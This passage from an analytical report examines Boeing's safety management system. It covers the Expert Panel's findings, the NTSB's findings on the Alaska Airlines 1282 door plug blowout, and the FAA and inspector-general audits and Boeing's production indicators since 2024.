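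Congress had directed part of the review at people who support delegated certification work, so they may have been overrepresented. These employees deal with aviation regulations every day and should know more about an SMS than the average mechanic. If they were overrepresented, the panel probably underestimated how poorly employees in general understood the SMS. They are also more exposed to pressure from managers who want an approval, so their accounts of retaliation may not be typical. The panel does not appear to have sought out people with known grievances. Dillinger said that, as far as she could recall, it had not interviewed any whistleblowers.

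Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Companies often do this before an outside inquiry, and the panel did not publish what the lawyers said. Some panel members felt that employees treated the conversation as an audit. A nervous employee might say "I don't know" to avoid a mistake and so seem to know less than they did, while a well-briefed employee might have known more about the SMS than usual.

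Outsiders cannot check much of this because panel members signed non-disclosure agreements with Boeing and the FAA and had to leave proprietary information out of the report. The public does not have the documents, survey questions or response rates. Members also could not use assistants to help examine the material. Disputes with Boeing may have influenced the unions' surveys, but the panel also used Boeing's own surveys.

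The panel did not conduct the same interviews at another manufacturer either. Many mechanics at Gulfstream or Airbus might also struggle to describe their employer's SMS. Panel members from airlines and other manufacturers could compare Boeing with what they knew from their own jobs, which is helpful but much weaker than a comparison using the same questions.

These weaknesses mainly affect the finding about employees' knowledge. The panel could establish from documents and the people in charge that a manual had no useful revision notes, that the training measures omitted competence, and that Boeing had no detailed procedure for business decisions. The finding about employees' knowledge is less precise, but it is consistent with the documents, and NTSB investigators later heard similar answers in separate interviews. It is safe to conclude that the lack of understanding was widespread, but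 this evidence does not show how large it was or whether it was worse on the factory floor than in engineering.

Dillinger told the committee in a written answer that the panel had found Boeing's safety culture strong and effective in some places, improving in others, and in need of much more attention elsewhere. This variation is easy to miss in the panel's general findings, and it is one reason the recommendation to measure awareness site by site was good.

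### Boeing's response

Boeing did not dispute the panel's main criticisms. After listing its efforts to encourage employees to speak, it said, "But there is more work to do" (Koenig, 2024, *Boeing safety 'disconnect' ripped in scathing report*). Senator Eric Schmitt complained that the company had no witness at the April hearing. Another panel member, Najmedin Meshkati of the University of Southern California, said the panel had offered to help Boeing with some of the problems during the interviews, but told Schmitt, "At least in my case, they didn't ask."

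Michael Delaney, the executive responsible for Boeing's safety management system, acknowledged in the *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* that the company still had work to do before every employee understood the link between quality and safety, and their own role in identifying hazards. This is close to the panel's central finding.

A year later, Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) described every action in the company's response to the panel as complete or substantially underway. Several changes addressed specific complaints. Employees could now track the progress of their Speak Up reports, and Boeing no longer assigned a report to the submitter's direct manager. New factory employees attended a four-hour session on how their work affects product safety, and managers received a guide for discussing the training with their teams.

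The Champions program doubled in 2024 to more than 1,000 participants, who took a five-week online course and then joined regular meetings. Boeing gave safety and quality training to nearly 160,000 employees that year, so there was roughly one champion for every 160 people trained. That may be enough to reach most departments, but probably not every shift and work team.

Employees also began to use Speak Up much more. De Luis told the senators that he had read of a 500 percent increase after the door plug accident in January 2024, and he wondered whether it would last. The increase seems to have lasted. Boeing reported that submissions rose 220 percent from 2023 to 2024 and nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. The company attributes this to growing trust, but greater publicity and a better website could also explain it. De Luis had asked Boeing whether an increase was good or bad and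 never got a clear answer.

### Later surveys

Boeing has regularly surveyed the people who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, through an outside company and with FAA oversight. The 2024 survey went to more than 900 Boeing employees, and 67 percent replied. The share who had perceived interference in their work during the previous 12 months fell from 13.9 percent in 2022 to 12.1 percent in 2023 and 8.9 percent in 2024. More than 99 percent knew how to report interference or where to find out. Boeing said that a 2025 survey, with a 62 percent response rate, showed a statistically significant improvement since 2022.

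These surveys are better evidence than the panel's interviews because they asked a defined group the same question over several years. But they cover a different subject, since a certification engineer may know how to report interference without understanding the rest of the SMS. The results also do not cover mechanics. At the hearing, Senator Tammy Duckworth cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of certification staff said they had experienced undue pressure. That figure is not directly comparable with the later 8.9 percent, because the later question covered only the previous year and used a different term.

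Boeing surveyed its entire workforce before announcing new company values in 2025. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg said he had suspected the comments on leadership would be "brutal" and that they were, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing sets new values after 'brutal' employee feedback*. FlightGlobal reported that the results covered whether leaders respond adequately to concerns and whether employees feel able to raise them without negative consequences. Both matter for an SMS because it depends on people reporting what they see.

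Morale then seems to have improved. Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) reported that 79 percent of employees were proud to work at the company, up 12 percentage points from the previous survey. Boeing acknowledged in *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) that employees still wanted leaders to be more visible on the factory floor, to listen and to act.

None of these published results measures whether employees understand the SMS. The panel had asked Boeing to measure this through awareness figures for each site and regular surveys about the system. Boeing may have collected this data privately, but publicly it has continued to report how many people it trains, most recently more than 182,000. Don Ruhmann, who succeeded Delaney as safety chief, told FlightGlobal in May 2025 that his office was doing its best to connect with every employee. In November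 2026, with output rising, Boeing's safety chief said the company needed to stay close to factory workers to keep difficult safety information flowing (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026).

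## What the Alaska Airlines door plug investigation found

On 5 January 2024, while the Expert Panel was still finishing its report, part of the cabin wall flew off a nearly new Boeing 737-9. Alaska Airlines flight 1282 had left Portland, Oregon, about six minutes earlier with 177 people on board and was climbing through 14,830 feet. The pilots landed back at Portland 14 minutes later. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, and seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries.

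The missing part was a door plug, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high that fills an opening where some 737s have an emergency exit. A plug cannot move outward until it slides up far enough to clear 12 stops, and four bolts keep it from sliding. The NTSB concluded that all four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, about three months before the accident. According to a Boeing engineering review, either of the two lower bolts alone would have held the plug. Without the bolts, the plug moved up by fractions of an inch during earlier flights until it came free.

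Boeing's SMS had been operational for more than two years when the company built this aircraft, so the investigation shows in unusual detail how the system handled one hazard Boeing already knew about.

### How the aircraft left the factory without the bolts

Spirit AeroSystems built the fuselage in Wichita, Kansas, and installed the plug with its bolts. The plug then had to be opened at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, so that Spirit's contractors could reach faulty rivets beside it.

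| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August | The fuselage arrives in Renton |
| 1 September | Boeing staff find five faulty rivets next to the plug |
| 6 September | A Spirit contractor records the rivets as replaced, but Boeing's quality staff find them "just painted over" |
| 11 September | Boeing rejects Spirit's view that the damage is acceptable |
| 14–17 September | Staff refer the delay to more senior managers twice |
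| 18 September | Someone opens the plug without creating a removal record |
| 19 September | Someone closes the plug without the bolts after the rivet repair |
| 20 September | An inspector signs off the job |

Boeing's procedures required a removal record whenever somebody disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record lists the steps for restoring the part and the inspections required afterward. On the evening of 17 September, somebody noted in the factory's tracking system that any removal would need a record first. Nobody created one, so nobody had a list that included the bolts, and no inspector knew to check the plug's closure. The inspector who signed off the job on 20 September confirmed that the rivet paperwork was complete but did not look at the aircraft. By then the cabin wall panels covered the plug.

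In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, board member J. Todd Inman described the accident using the "Swiss cheese model", in which disaster follows when the holes in several layers of defense line up. Several of these layers depended on the same document, so their failing together was less a matter of bad luck than the image suggests. Without that record, there were no instructions for replacing the bolts, no inspection and no warning to the final inspector. An analyst who counted these as three separate safeguards would have badly underestimated the risk.

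Another safeguard, independent of the removal record, requires staff who leave a job unfinished to mark which steps someone must repeat later. Staff marked these steps incorrectly on the work order for checking the fuselage before insulation goes in. The NTSB thinks correct marking might have led someone to reinspect the area and notice the missing bolts.

But Boeing employees had already exchanged a photograph of the plug without its bolts. They sent it by text message on 19 September while discussing how to restore the cabin interior, and it shows three of the four empty bolt positions. Apparently none of them realized what was wrong. A second check would have helped only if the person doing it knew what a properly closed plug looks like.

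Funk (2025) reported in *NTSB Chair says systemic failures led to door plug flying off Boeing* that only one of the 24 members of the door team had removed a plug before. That employee was on leave on the days the plug was opened and closed, and no member of the team was on duty when it was closed. None of the people who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened or closed it, and Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days. The NTSB therefore could not establish whether the person who opened the plug misunderstood the rule about records, forgot it or ignored it.

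This failure seems to have been rare. After the accident, the FAA ordered inspections of 171 aircraft of the same model, and every plug that airlines checked had its bolts. Boeing also found documents for 62 earlier openings or removals of plugs on 28 aircraft since 2018, all with the required removal records. Boeing's findings are weaker evidence, because a search of the records would not find an opening that nobody had recorded.

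### Ten years of trouble with removals

Unlike the missing bolts, problems with removal records were not unusual. Boeing's instruction on when and how to create a removal record was more than 50 pages long. It linked to other instructions and listed more cases where a record was unnecessary than cases where one was required. Boeing revised it substantively 11 times between 2013 and 2023.

The trouble left traces in several places:

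- From 2018 to 2023, the instruction came up in 16 regulatory compliance issues. Boeing disclosed nine of them, and the FAA raised the other seven.
- Internal audits repeatedly found unauthorized removals on several production lines, including the 737 line in 2021.
- Employees submitted 35 Speak Up reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024, a period that includes the first months after the accident.
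- From 2020 to 2023, Boeing issued 12 quality alerts on the subject. One of them, reminding all employees to document removals, went out on 24 July 2023, eight weeks before someone opened the plug.

Most of the issues Boeing disclosed sound minor, such as loose connectors or the wrong seat fittings, but in one case a wing panel separated in flight. That case should have shown that a mistake in the removal process could cause a part to come off an aircraft in the air.

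The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions, but none of them solved the problem. Boeing's former head of total quality told investigators that the instruction had grown so long because the company clarified it or added information when staff failed to follow it. These changes further complicated a document that people already found too complicated. The NTSB thinks workers who struggle with such an instruction are more likely to decide, wrongly, that a task needs no record.

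The NTSB argued that these problems were warnings, citing 1930 research by Herbert Heinrich, who held that many minor incidents and near misses precede each serious accident. This is doubtful as a general rule, since Elliott and colleagues found only a weak link between everyday injuries and major accidents. The evidence that these particular problems were warnings is much better, because they involved the same process that failed in September 2023.

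### Where risk management fell short

In June 2023 Boeing opened a safety risk assessment called "Removals", partly because data showed recurring problems with the instruction. The assessment was still unfinished when the plug was opened three months later and when the aircraft lost the plug in January 2024. At the NTSB's public hearing in August 2024, Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president for quality, said Boeing had received several Speak Up reports about removals and begun a review, but had not implemented the results before the accident. Ostrower and Guisbond reported her testimony live for the trade publication The Air Current.

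Three months is a defensible amount of time to study a process used on every Boeing airliner production line, but Boeing had been revising the instruction since 2013, and its SMS had been operational since June 2021. The company could have introduced a temporary control while the assessment continued, such as having an inspector check every area opened for repairs. The published evidence does not show whether anyone considered this.

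The rivet delay received faster attention. Boeing staff reported the fault on 1 September, and by 17 September it had reached the highest of three management tiers, which included a director. Boeing therefore had an effective way to raise production delays with senior managers. One job on one aircraft is far easier to settle than a company-wide process, but the same managers could have asked whether the removal record was ready.

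Boeing's other important omission concerned its workforce. Production of the 737 fell from about 52 a month before 2018 to fewer than ten a month at the low point after 2020, and many experienced employees left during the slowdown. When Boeing began to increase production in 2022, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. An executive in charge of the 737 program estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to 25 or 30 percent over ten years.

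Lund told investigators that she was not aware of any risk assessment of this change, and the NTSB found that Boeing had not conducted one. The finding is probably right. Although a senior executive might not know of an assessment someone else had done, Boeing was a party to the investigation and had every reason to produce one if it existed.

According to the NTSB, before changing the production rate, Boeing usually reviewed factors that affected its ability to build aircraft, such as supplies and the number of available workers. A full safety assessment would also have covered what mistakes inexperienced workers might make and whether those mistakes could cause an accident.

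Part 5, had it applied, might not have required Boeing to do this assessment in 2022. It requires risk management only after certain events, such as the revision of a system, and replacing experienced workers with new ones does not change the written procedures. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its duty began only when monitoring revealed a problem. By early 2023, experienced employees were reporting that their new colleagues needed more training. Boeing opened an assessment of training too, but it was also unfinished when the factory built the accident aircraft.

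New members of the door team trained informally by following an experienced colleague for a few months, with no list of tasks to master and no record of what they had learned. This probably worked for jobs that came up on every aircraft. But between the start of 2022 and September 2023, the Renton factory recorded plug openings or removals on only six aircraft while producing at least 30 a month for much of that time, so most new employees never saw a plug opened or removed.

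### Why quality data did not bring an earlier response

An FAA witness said at the hearing that the agency expected any issue Boeing's quality system identified to alert the SMS that a safety risk management exercise was needed.

A manufacturer can't practically do a full risk assessment of every defect. Lund testified that before the accident every 737 fuselage delivered to Boeing had defects, according to KSL's *Boeing details production issues at 737 MAX 9 mid-air emergency hearing*. Fully assessing each defect would have left the factory little time for other work. A workable system needs a quick way to choose which problems to examine, based on how often they recur and how serious their consequences could be.

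Boeing mostly chose by waiting until a production indicator passed a threshold. The NTSB considered this reactive, because a company learns of a problem only after the numbers have worsened. The method was particularly unsuited to missing removal records, which are hard to count, unlike loose connectors. Boeing discovered that this aircraft lacked a removal record only because the plug came off and investigators looked. The number of known cases might therefore stay low while the problem gets worse.

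Under the system the FAA witness described, Boeing's staff would have compared the audits, Speak Up reports and compliance issues and recognized a single hazard: people sometimes removed parts from aircraft without leaving any sign of it. This work was part of safety assurance, which Boeing was still integrating with its quality system at the time of the accident.

### What production staff knew

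The NTSB asked 15 people about the SMS, including Boeing production workers, quality staff and front-line managers, as well as some of Spirit's contractors. None could say what an SMS was or what Boeing's safety policy required. Most thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work. Ostrower and Guisbond reported that Inman read out one experienced employee's attempt at a definition, which ended, "I think it's just what they have like on the walls".

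The sample is small but still informative. If one in five people on the production line could have explained an SMS, there would be about a 4 percent chance that none of 15 people picked at random could. However, the NTSB interviewed staff whose jobs might have given them some knowledge of the plug, not a random sample, and some may have been reluctant to guess when talking to federal accident investigators.

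The result also fits what the Expert Panel had heard from a much larger group. Boeing's annual SMS course was compulsory, so some of the Boeing staff in this group had probably taken it two or three times, unless they were all very new.

Interviewees gave more mixed answers about using the SMS than about defining it. Most knew about Speak Up or the other ways to report a concern, though few had used them. Most were comfortable telling their manager about a concern. Some described features of a good safety culture without knowing the term. Others doubted that a report would achieve anything or feared that it would count against them. One manager feared reprisals for reporting problems, and a door team lead did not trust the promise of anonymity.

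Ostrower and Guisbond reported that witnesses at the hearing were confused about how contractors could file safety reports, until Boeing's head of SMS confirmed that Spirit's contract workers in Renton had no access to Speak Up. One contractor had a report in the system, but other witnesses suggested that a Boeing employee had submitted it for them. These contractors repaired faults on Boeing's aircraft every day, so they were well placed to notice that the rules for opening up a fuselage were confusing, but they had no direct way to report this through Boeing's SMS. Asked whether front-line employees could recognize a good safety culture, the head of SMS replied, "This is a new space for us."

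Accounts of pressure on the production line differ. The NTSB wrote that several people mentioned workplace pressure but most did not consider it undue, and that nobody reported being pressured to do work beyond their abilities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reported that workers had told investigators they felt rushed and were asked to do jobs they were not qualified for.

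Both accounts could be accurate, since an employee can be asked to do an unfamiliar job without feeling forced to. The door team lead on duty on 18 September told the NTSB that his manager had asked him to open what turned out to be a plug. He had never opened one and did not have the tools. He said he told the manager the job would require special tools. He also said he was sure his crew had not opened the plug. His manager did not remember asking for it to be opened.

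The NTSB had planned a much better test, a safety culture survey of employees in Renton. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced the survey at the hearing and asked Boeing's witnesses to commit to helping with it. The survey was ready to start on 1 October 2024, but the machinists' union went on strike about two weeks earlier. The NTSB postponed it until at least mid-January so that the dispute would not bias the answers. The strike lasted seven weeks, and in December the NTSB cancelled the survey because the results would no longer reflect the culture as it was in September 2023.

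That reasoning is sound for an investigation into the cause of one accident, although even the October survey would have come a year after the factory built the aircraft. A late survey could still have shown how well employees understood the SMS after the accident and given later researchers a point of comparison. Without a survey, the NTSB concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture, including whether there was improper pressure on the production line. The investigation therefore neither supports nor refutes the common claim that a bad safety culture caused the accident.

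### What the FAA was watching

The FAA employee who advised Boeing on developing its SMS told investigators that the company had done well and that the FAA had watched it carry out the system's processes and procedures. This account is relevant, but it comes from someone who had helped with the project, and the FAA did not go on to conduct regular surveillance of the SMS.

None of the FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had been trained to oversee an SMS, and most had not yet taken a course on what one involves. An FAA manager said the agency had no guidance for overseeing a program that no regulation required. The inspectors were hardly to blame, but for three years Boeing could point to a system the FAA had accepted while the inspectors responsible for its factories lacked the training and guidance to judge whether it worked.

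The FAA also had trouble connecting information it already had. It had assigned five inspectors to 737 production. Between October 2022 and September 2023, FAA audits in Renton produced 68 alleged cases of non-compliance, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instruction. Yet the agency had dealt with 16 compliance issues involving that instruction since 2018, and inspectors told the NTSB they knew it had a history of problems.

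The FAA's tools are part of the explanation. The agency planned each year's audits with a risk assessment tool, which rated the Renton factory as high risk. The factory would have received that rating every year because of Boeing's size and reliance on suppliers, whatever the inspectors found. None of those interviewed knew how the tool selected areas for them to examine. The FAA also normally destroyed its compliance records five years after closing a case, which makes it harder to recognize a problem that has lasted ten years.

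Brian Kilgroe, the FAA's principal inspector for Boeing's production certificate, told the hearing that his biggest question was "why is it so difficult to sustain a corrective action for the long-term". The FAA already had good reason to ask this in 2015, when it settled with Boeing.

### The finding on the SMS

The NTSB found that Boeing's SMS was "an immature program" in the two years before the factory built the aircraft, lacked formal FAA oversight, and did not proactively identify the risk of this quality escape. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), a press release issued on the day the board met, used the word "inadequate" instead. "Immature" is milder, since it implies that the system would have improved with time. It also matches Boeing's account that the SMS was not due to be fully integrated on the production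 line until about 2025.

Boeing had opened its assessment of removals before the accident. The NTSB used the phrase "did not proactively identify" because the company started the assessment in response to problems that had already occurred and did not finish it in time.

In its official statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal process. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. The SMS is not in that statement, and the board did not claim that the accident happened because Boeing's SMS was unfinished. People who cite the case as proof that manufacturers need an SMS often overlook this.

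The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* lists eight recommendations to Boeing, three of which concern how the company manages risk:

| Number | What the NTSB asked Boeing to do |
|---|---|
| A-25-28 | Apply its updated risk management process to the removal instruction, so that the guidance on when a record is needed becomes clear and concise |
| A-25-32 | Revise the risk management process so that it finds the root causes of compliance problems in manufacturing and evaluates whether corrective actions work |
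| A-25-33 | Develop a process that identifies quality escapes caused by human error, assesses what contributed to the errors and reduces the risk |

The second of these is much the same as what Boeing had promised in the 2015 settlement. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel on Boeing's safety culture.

The recommendation on human error fills a gap in Boeing's quality manual. The manual explained what to do with a part that was damaged or did not match its design, but its instructions were mostly written for cases where staff had a physical part to examine and tag, which they do not have when a bolt is missing. Investigating the error also matters because the remedy depends on the cause. Someone who does not know the rule needs training, someone who forgets needs a reminder or a physical barrier, and someone who skips the record to save time may need a shorter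 form or a less demanding schedule.

The NTSB called the original mistake a "lapse", its term for forgetting a step or departing from an intended plan. It had no firm basis for this, because it did not know who opened the plug or what that person understood.

By the time the report came out, Boeing had revised the removal instruction in June 2024, given staff more training, and changed its computer system so that only people who had completed that training could start a removal record. The last change should reduce the number of badly completed records, but it may also tempt workers without the training to remove parts without a record when no qualified colleague is available to start one.

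A planned change to the plug is more convincing because it does not rely on anyone's memory. Two extra devices would hold the plug down even without the bolts, and workers could not install the cabin wall panels until those devices were engaged. Removed bolts would hang from short cords, so anyone looking at the plug would see that the job was unfinished. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start fitting the design to new aircraft in 2026, once it was certified.

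### Whether a mature SMS would have prevented the accident

In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation*, Homendy argued that the deficiencies behind the accident should have been evident to Boeing and the FAA from the audits, employee reports, alerts and compliance issues, and were therefore preventable. Most of this is persuasive, because Boeing had already grouped these warnings together and opened an assessment, whereas the six warranty claims in the FAA's example of the failed alternator coupling were hard to spot among unrelated complaints.

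In a mature SMS, noticing the hazard would still not have been enough to keep the bolts in this aircraft. Analysts would also have had to rate the risk as serious, even though most known cases had been minor, and choose a control that worked, when the obvious choice was a twelfth revision of the instruction. The control would then have had to reach the Renton factory by September 2023.

If, for illustration, a mature system had a 70 percent chance of succeeding at each of these steps, it would have prevented the accident about one time in three. At 90 percent for each step, it would have done so 73 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the calculation shows why it is risky to assume that a system with every component in place would have stopped this mistake.

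Choosing the control seems the most doubtful step. Boeing already had a rule that would have prevented the accident, and somebody did not follow it. Another rule, reminder or training course would have depended on the same people in the same factory. The new plug design would have been much more reliable. But a team assessing removals across all of Boeing's airliners might never have looked closely enough at door plugs to think of it, because until January 2024 they were only one of many parts that workers occasionally had to disturb.

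Board member Michael Graham was more pessimistic. He doubted that Boeing's systems in 2023 could have caught such errors and prevented a similar accident, even if workers had documented this removal and replaced the bolts. He cited failures in training, guidance, auditing and the quality system as well as the SMS. If he is right, improving the SMS alone would not have been enough. Spirit had also introduced the basics of an SMS throughout the company before the accident, and the faulty rivets came from one of its suppliers.

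An ordinary quality system could also have prevented the accident, if it had included a removal instruction that people could follow and corrective actions that solved the problem the first few times. Boeing had been responsible for both long before it adopted an SMS. The strongest argument for adding an SMS is that it should make someone ask what accident a recurring paperwork problem could cause, and give that person the authority to insist on an answer. Boeing had begun to ask this in June 2023, but its system did not require it to work at a pace that matched the danger.

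This one accident is poor evidence of how often Boeing's SMS failed, because investigators studied it precisely because the system had failed to prevent it. If the SMS had stopped other quality escapes between 2021 and 2023, the NTSB would have had no accidents to investigate in those cases. The accident is much better evidence of how much assurance FAA acceptance provided. Three years after the agency accepted the system, a hazard that Boeing had known about for a decade was still uncontrolled on its busiest production line.

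## Audits and production data since 2024

The door plug accident led to audits, inspections and new measurements that continued through 2026. Most of them concern how well Boeing builds aircraft, which is only indirect evidence about its SMS. Workmanship may improve because the SMS works, but also because of slower production, more inspectors, or scrutiny from a regulator that has stopped the company from expanding output.

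### The FAA's special audit

About a year before the accident, Senator Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the FAA for a special audit of Boeing's production. The acting administrator turned her down because the agency was already doing individual audits. At a June 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Oversight of Aviation Manufacturing* (2025), Cantwell said the FAA had done 298 of these at Boeing and Spirit in 2022 and 2023. She asked again for a special audit a week after the accident, and the FAA started one the next day.

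Few of the audit results are public. Cantwell, citing news reports, said the FAA had found 97 instances of noncompliance at Boeing and 21 at Spirit. The FAA (2024) confirmed only that it had found problems in Boeing's manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. It said it could not release more during an investigation. Cantwell described the 97 as products that did not meet FAA standards, but the three areas the FAA listed also cover procedures. Some of the 97 may therefore be cases in which a technician did a job incorrectly but the part was sound.

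Figures in DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, suggest that the FAA opened roughly 400 compliance cases against Boeing in the three fiscal years to September 2023. At that rate, 97 cases would have taken eight or nine months, whereas the special audit took place in January and February 2024. The two counts may use different units, but the most likely reason for the difference is that the FAA looked harder, not that the factory had suddenly become worse. Michael Whitaker, the FAA administrator, told the senators that the agency had been "too hands off, too focused on paperwork audits".

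None of the published findings concerns the SMS. Cantwell said engineers had struggled with basic questions about quality control policies, much as other employees had struggled to explain the SMS. Boeing's quality system is far older than its SMS, so the newness of the SMS is probably not the only reason employees struggled to explain it.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's staff worked on their audit from July 2022 to August 2024, so much of their evidence predates the accident. They found that the FAA had completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. If each audit had examined a different process, the FAA would have covered fewer than one in 20.

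FAA inspectors largely chose what to look at, and they rarely visited outside the first shift on weekdays. Unless they found a problem, their database did not record which process they had examined. The FAA therefore could not calculate how often a process failed its audits or list the processes that nobody had checked.

The FAA's compliance database could not easily show whether a new problem repeated an old one, so inspectors relied on memory. They treated each recurrence of problems with tools and debris as a separate case, and both problems continued. On at least three occasions, the FAA accepted the same root cause for repeated problems at a supplier, which Boeing described as "institutionalized inertia" in an inherited way of building. The FAA then accepted changes to inspections, which would do little to address that cause.

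DOT OIG also looked at first article inspections, in which a manufacturer fully checks an early part to show that its process can produce what the design requires. For the 787, only one of seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. That match would happen by chance one time in seven, so it is weak evidence at best that complete inspections prevent errors. There is stronger evidence that the inspections were neglected, since one supplier did its first on the 534th section it built. Rework of faulty supplier parts on the 787 led to more than $5.8 billion in losses.

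On the SMS, the inspector general found that the FAA had audited Boeing's system only once, in June 2021. This is probably the same review that Boeing dates to July. The FAA found no noncompliance but suggested three improvements:

- remove language from the policy that contradicted a just culture
- let suppliers feed risks into the system
- explain better to employees why the company had taken a safety action

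These were good suggestions, but the FAA did not follow them up with another formal review. Three years later, Spirit's contract workers in Renton still had no access to Speak Up, and the Expert Panel had found that Boeing communicated poorly with employees about the SMS.

The most serious finding concerned noncompliances found by the manufacturing quality system. When the auditors asked how these reached the SMS, Boeing's representatives said that the quality system managed them itself and did not interface with the SMS. The 2015 settlement had called for an integrated system that would apply lessons from past noncompliances. Without data on noncompliances, Boeing could not have used the SMS to identify a recurring quality problem that might cause an accident.

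DOT OIG made 16 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. Four bear most directly on the SMS and on Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft:

| Number | What the FAA agreed to do | Its target date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Assess whether its compliance database can track deadlines and spot repeated problems, and change it if necessary | 30 September 2027 |
| 10 | Set up a process for judging Boeing's root causes and corrective actions | 30 September 2025 |
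| 12 | Evaluate Boeing's SMS periodically, including its link to the quality system | 30 September 2025 |
| 13 | Set measurable criteria that Boeing must meet before it regains certification authority | 30 September 2025 |

The FAA's new order on overseeing manufacturers' safety management systems took effect one day before the target date for recommendation 12 and appears to meet much of that recommendation. The order sets out a procedure, but the FAA has not published an evaluation of Boeing's system. The current status of the four recommendations is not clear from public statements. Boeing must fully implement its mandatory SMS four months before the database is due. If the FAA needs until then to finish the database, its inspectors may begin checking the new system while they still have poor means of spotting a repeated fault.

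### Boeing's plan and its six indicators

In February 2024 Whitaker gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan addressing the findings of both the special audit and the Expert Panel. Boeing presented it on 30 May. According to the FAA, the plan had to cover a stronger SMS, simpler work instructions, supplier oversight, training and internal audits. Boeing also had to identify the results of completed actions and explain how it would check that those results lasted. Senior FAA officials would meet with the company weekly to review its performance figures and would review its progress monthly.

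The plan includes six indicators of the production system's health, which are defined on Boeing's web page *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, last updated in July 2026. The results below come from that page and another Boeing web page, *Safety*.

| Indicator | What Boeing measures | Result on the two pages |
|---|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Share of current staff judged proficient in core skills | None |
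| Notice of Escape rework hours | Time spent fixing faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories | None |
| Supplier shortages | Shortages per day from the same sources | None |
| Rework hours per airplane | Time spent redoing work in final assembly | Rework hours 25 percent better in early 2026 than a year before |
| Travelers at factory rollout | Unfinished jobs that leave final assembly with the aircraft | Unfinished work on the 737 down 50 percent since March 2024 |
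| Ticketing performance | Quality escapes per certified ("ticketed") aircraft before delivery | None |

Boeing (2026) states in its sustainability report that each indicator has "defined criteria" that trigger risk monitoring and corrective action through the SMS. The report does not specify the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how far an indicator must worsen before Boeing acts.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Boeing allows an average of five unfinished jobs per aircraft at rollout, and the average rises to eight. Staff open a risk assessment and ask which jobs people are postponing and what could go wrong when someone finishes them later, in another place, with other parts in the way. If one of those jobs is securing a fuselage panel, the worst outcome is the loss of that panel in flight. A manager might then rule that no aircraft leaves its position until that job is done, and the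 team would monitor whether the rule worked.

Boeing already has a control of roughly this kind. Before moving an aircraft along the line, staff assess whether the move would create a hazard. They had assessed more than 10,000 moves by July 2026.

The indicators partly close the gap that the inspector general found, because they feed production data into the SMS. Boeing now says that the quality system and the SMS "work together", and lists audit findings and manufacturing data among the SMS's sources. That would be a real change since 2024, but nobody outside the company has yet published a check on whether it works in practice.

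The six indicators probably would not have prevented the door plug accident. The faulty rivets would have added to the hours spent on suppliers' mistakes, and the delay might have added to the unfinished work, but no indicator counts parts removed without a record. The indicators measure conditions in which mistakes are more likely, so they are much more useful for deciding where to look than for finding one missing bolt. Like the thresholds that the NTSB criticized, they also reflect problems that have already begun.

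Boeing's new audits of removals would also miss a case like the door plug, which a Renton worker opened without documenting it. The company has halved the length of its removal instruction and now audits removals at random, but it samples only documented ones. Its new checks on whether people follow their work instructions are more likely to catch an undocumented removal, but only if someone is watching when it happens.

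A more promising effort is Design Build Safety, in which Boeing selects parts of an aircraft where a defect could be dangerous, such as the horizontal stabilizer. Engineers and production staff compare the drawings with the build plan, watch people do the work, and note anything that might lead to a mistake. They then design extra controls, which may include changing the part itself. Boeing carried out more than 20 of these reviews in 2024. Because the reviews start from a possible accident rather than poor production data, they might lead a team to examine an unusual part that rarely causes trouble. Boeing has described the method but has not published what the teams found.

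Under the process the company describes for escalating serious risks, the presidents of its business units review safety risks and choose which ones to present to the chief executive, who holds SMS reviews at least bimonthly. The board's safety committee hears about SMS performance at every meeting. A president who is also responsible for deliveries may be slow to pass on a risk that would delay them. The safety chief, Don Ruhmann, has separate access to the board, which offers some protection against this. He oversees a little over 1,200 people, according to Aerospace America.

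### How much the published figures show

The two results in the table are encouraging. Unfinished work contributed to the door plug accident, because the fuselage moved down the line while the rivets still needed repair. Halving such work should mean that workers reopen finished areas less often. Boeing also reports 40 percent fewer defects in 737 fuselage assembly than in 2025, and 80 to 90 percent fewer lost tools where it has introduced new controls.

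All of these figures are percentage changes given without a starting point, so they don't show the actual levels. A 25 percent improvement could mean that rework fell from 400 hours to 300, or from 40 to 30. Scott Hamilton complained in the trade publication Leeham News that Boeing had issued press releases about its progress with little supporting data. Boeing has since published more, but still not the underlying numbers.

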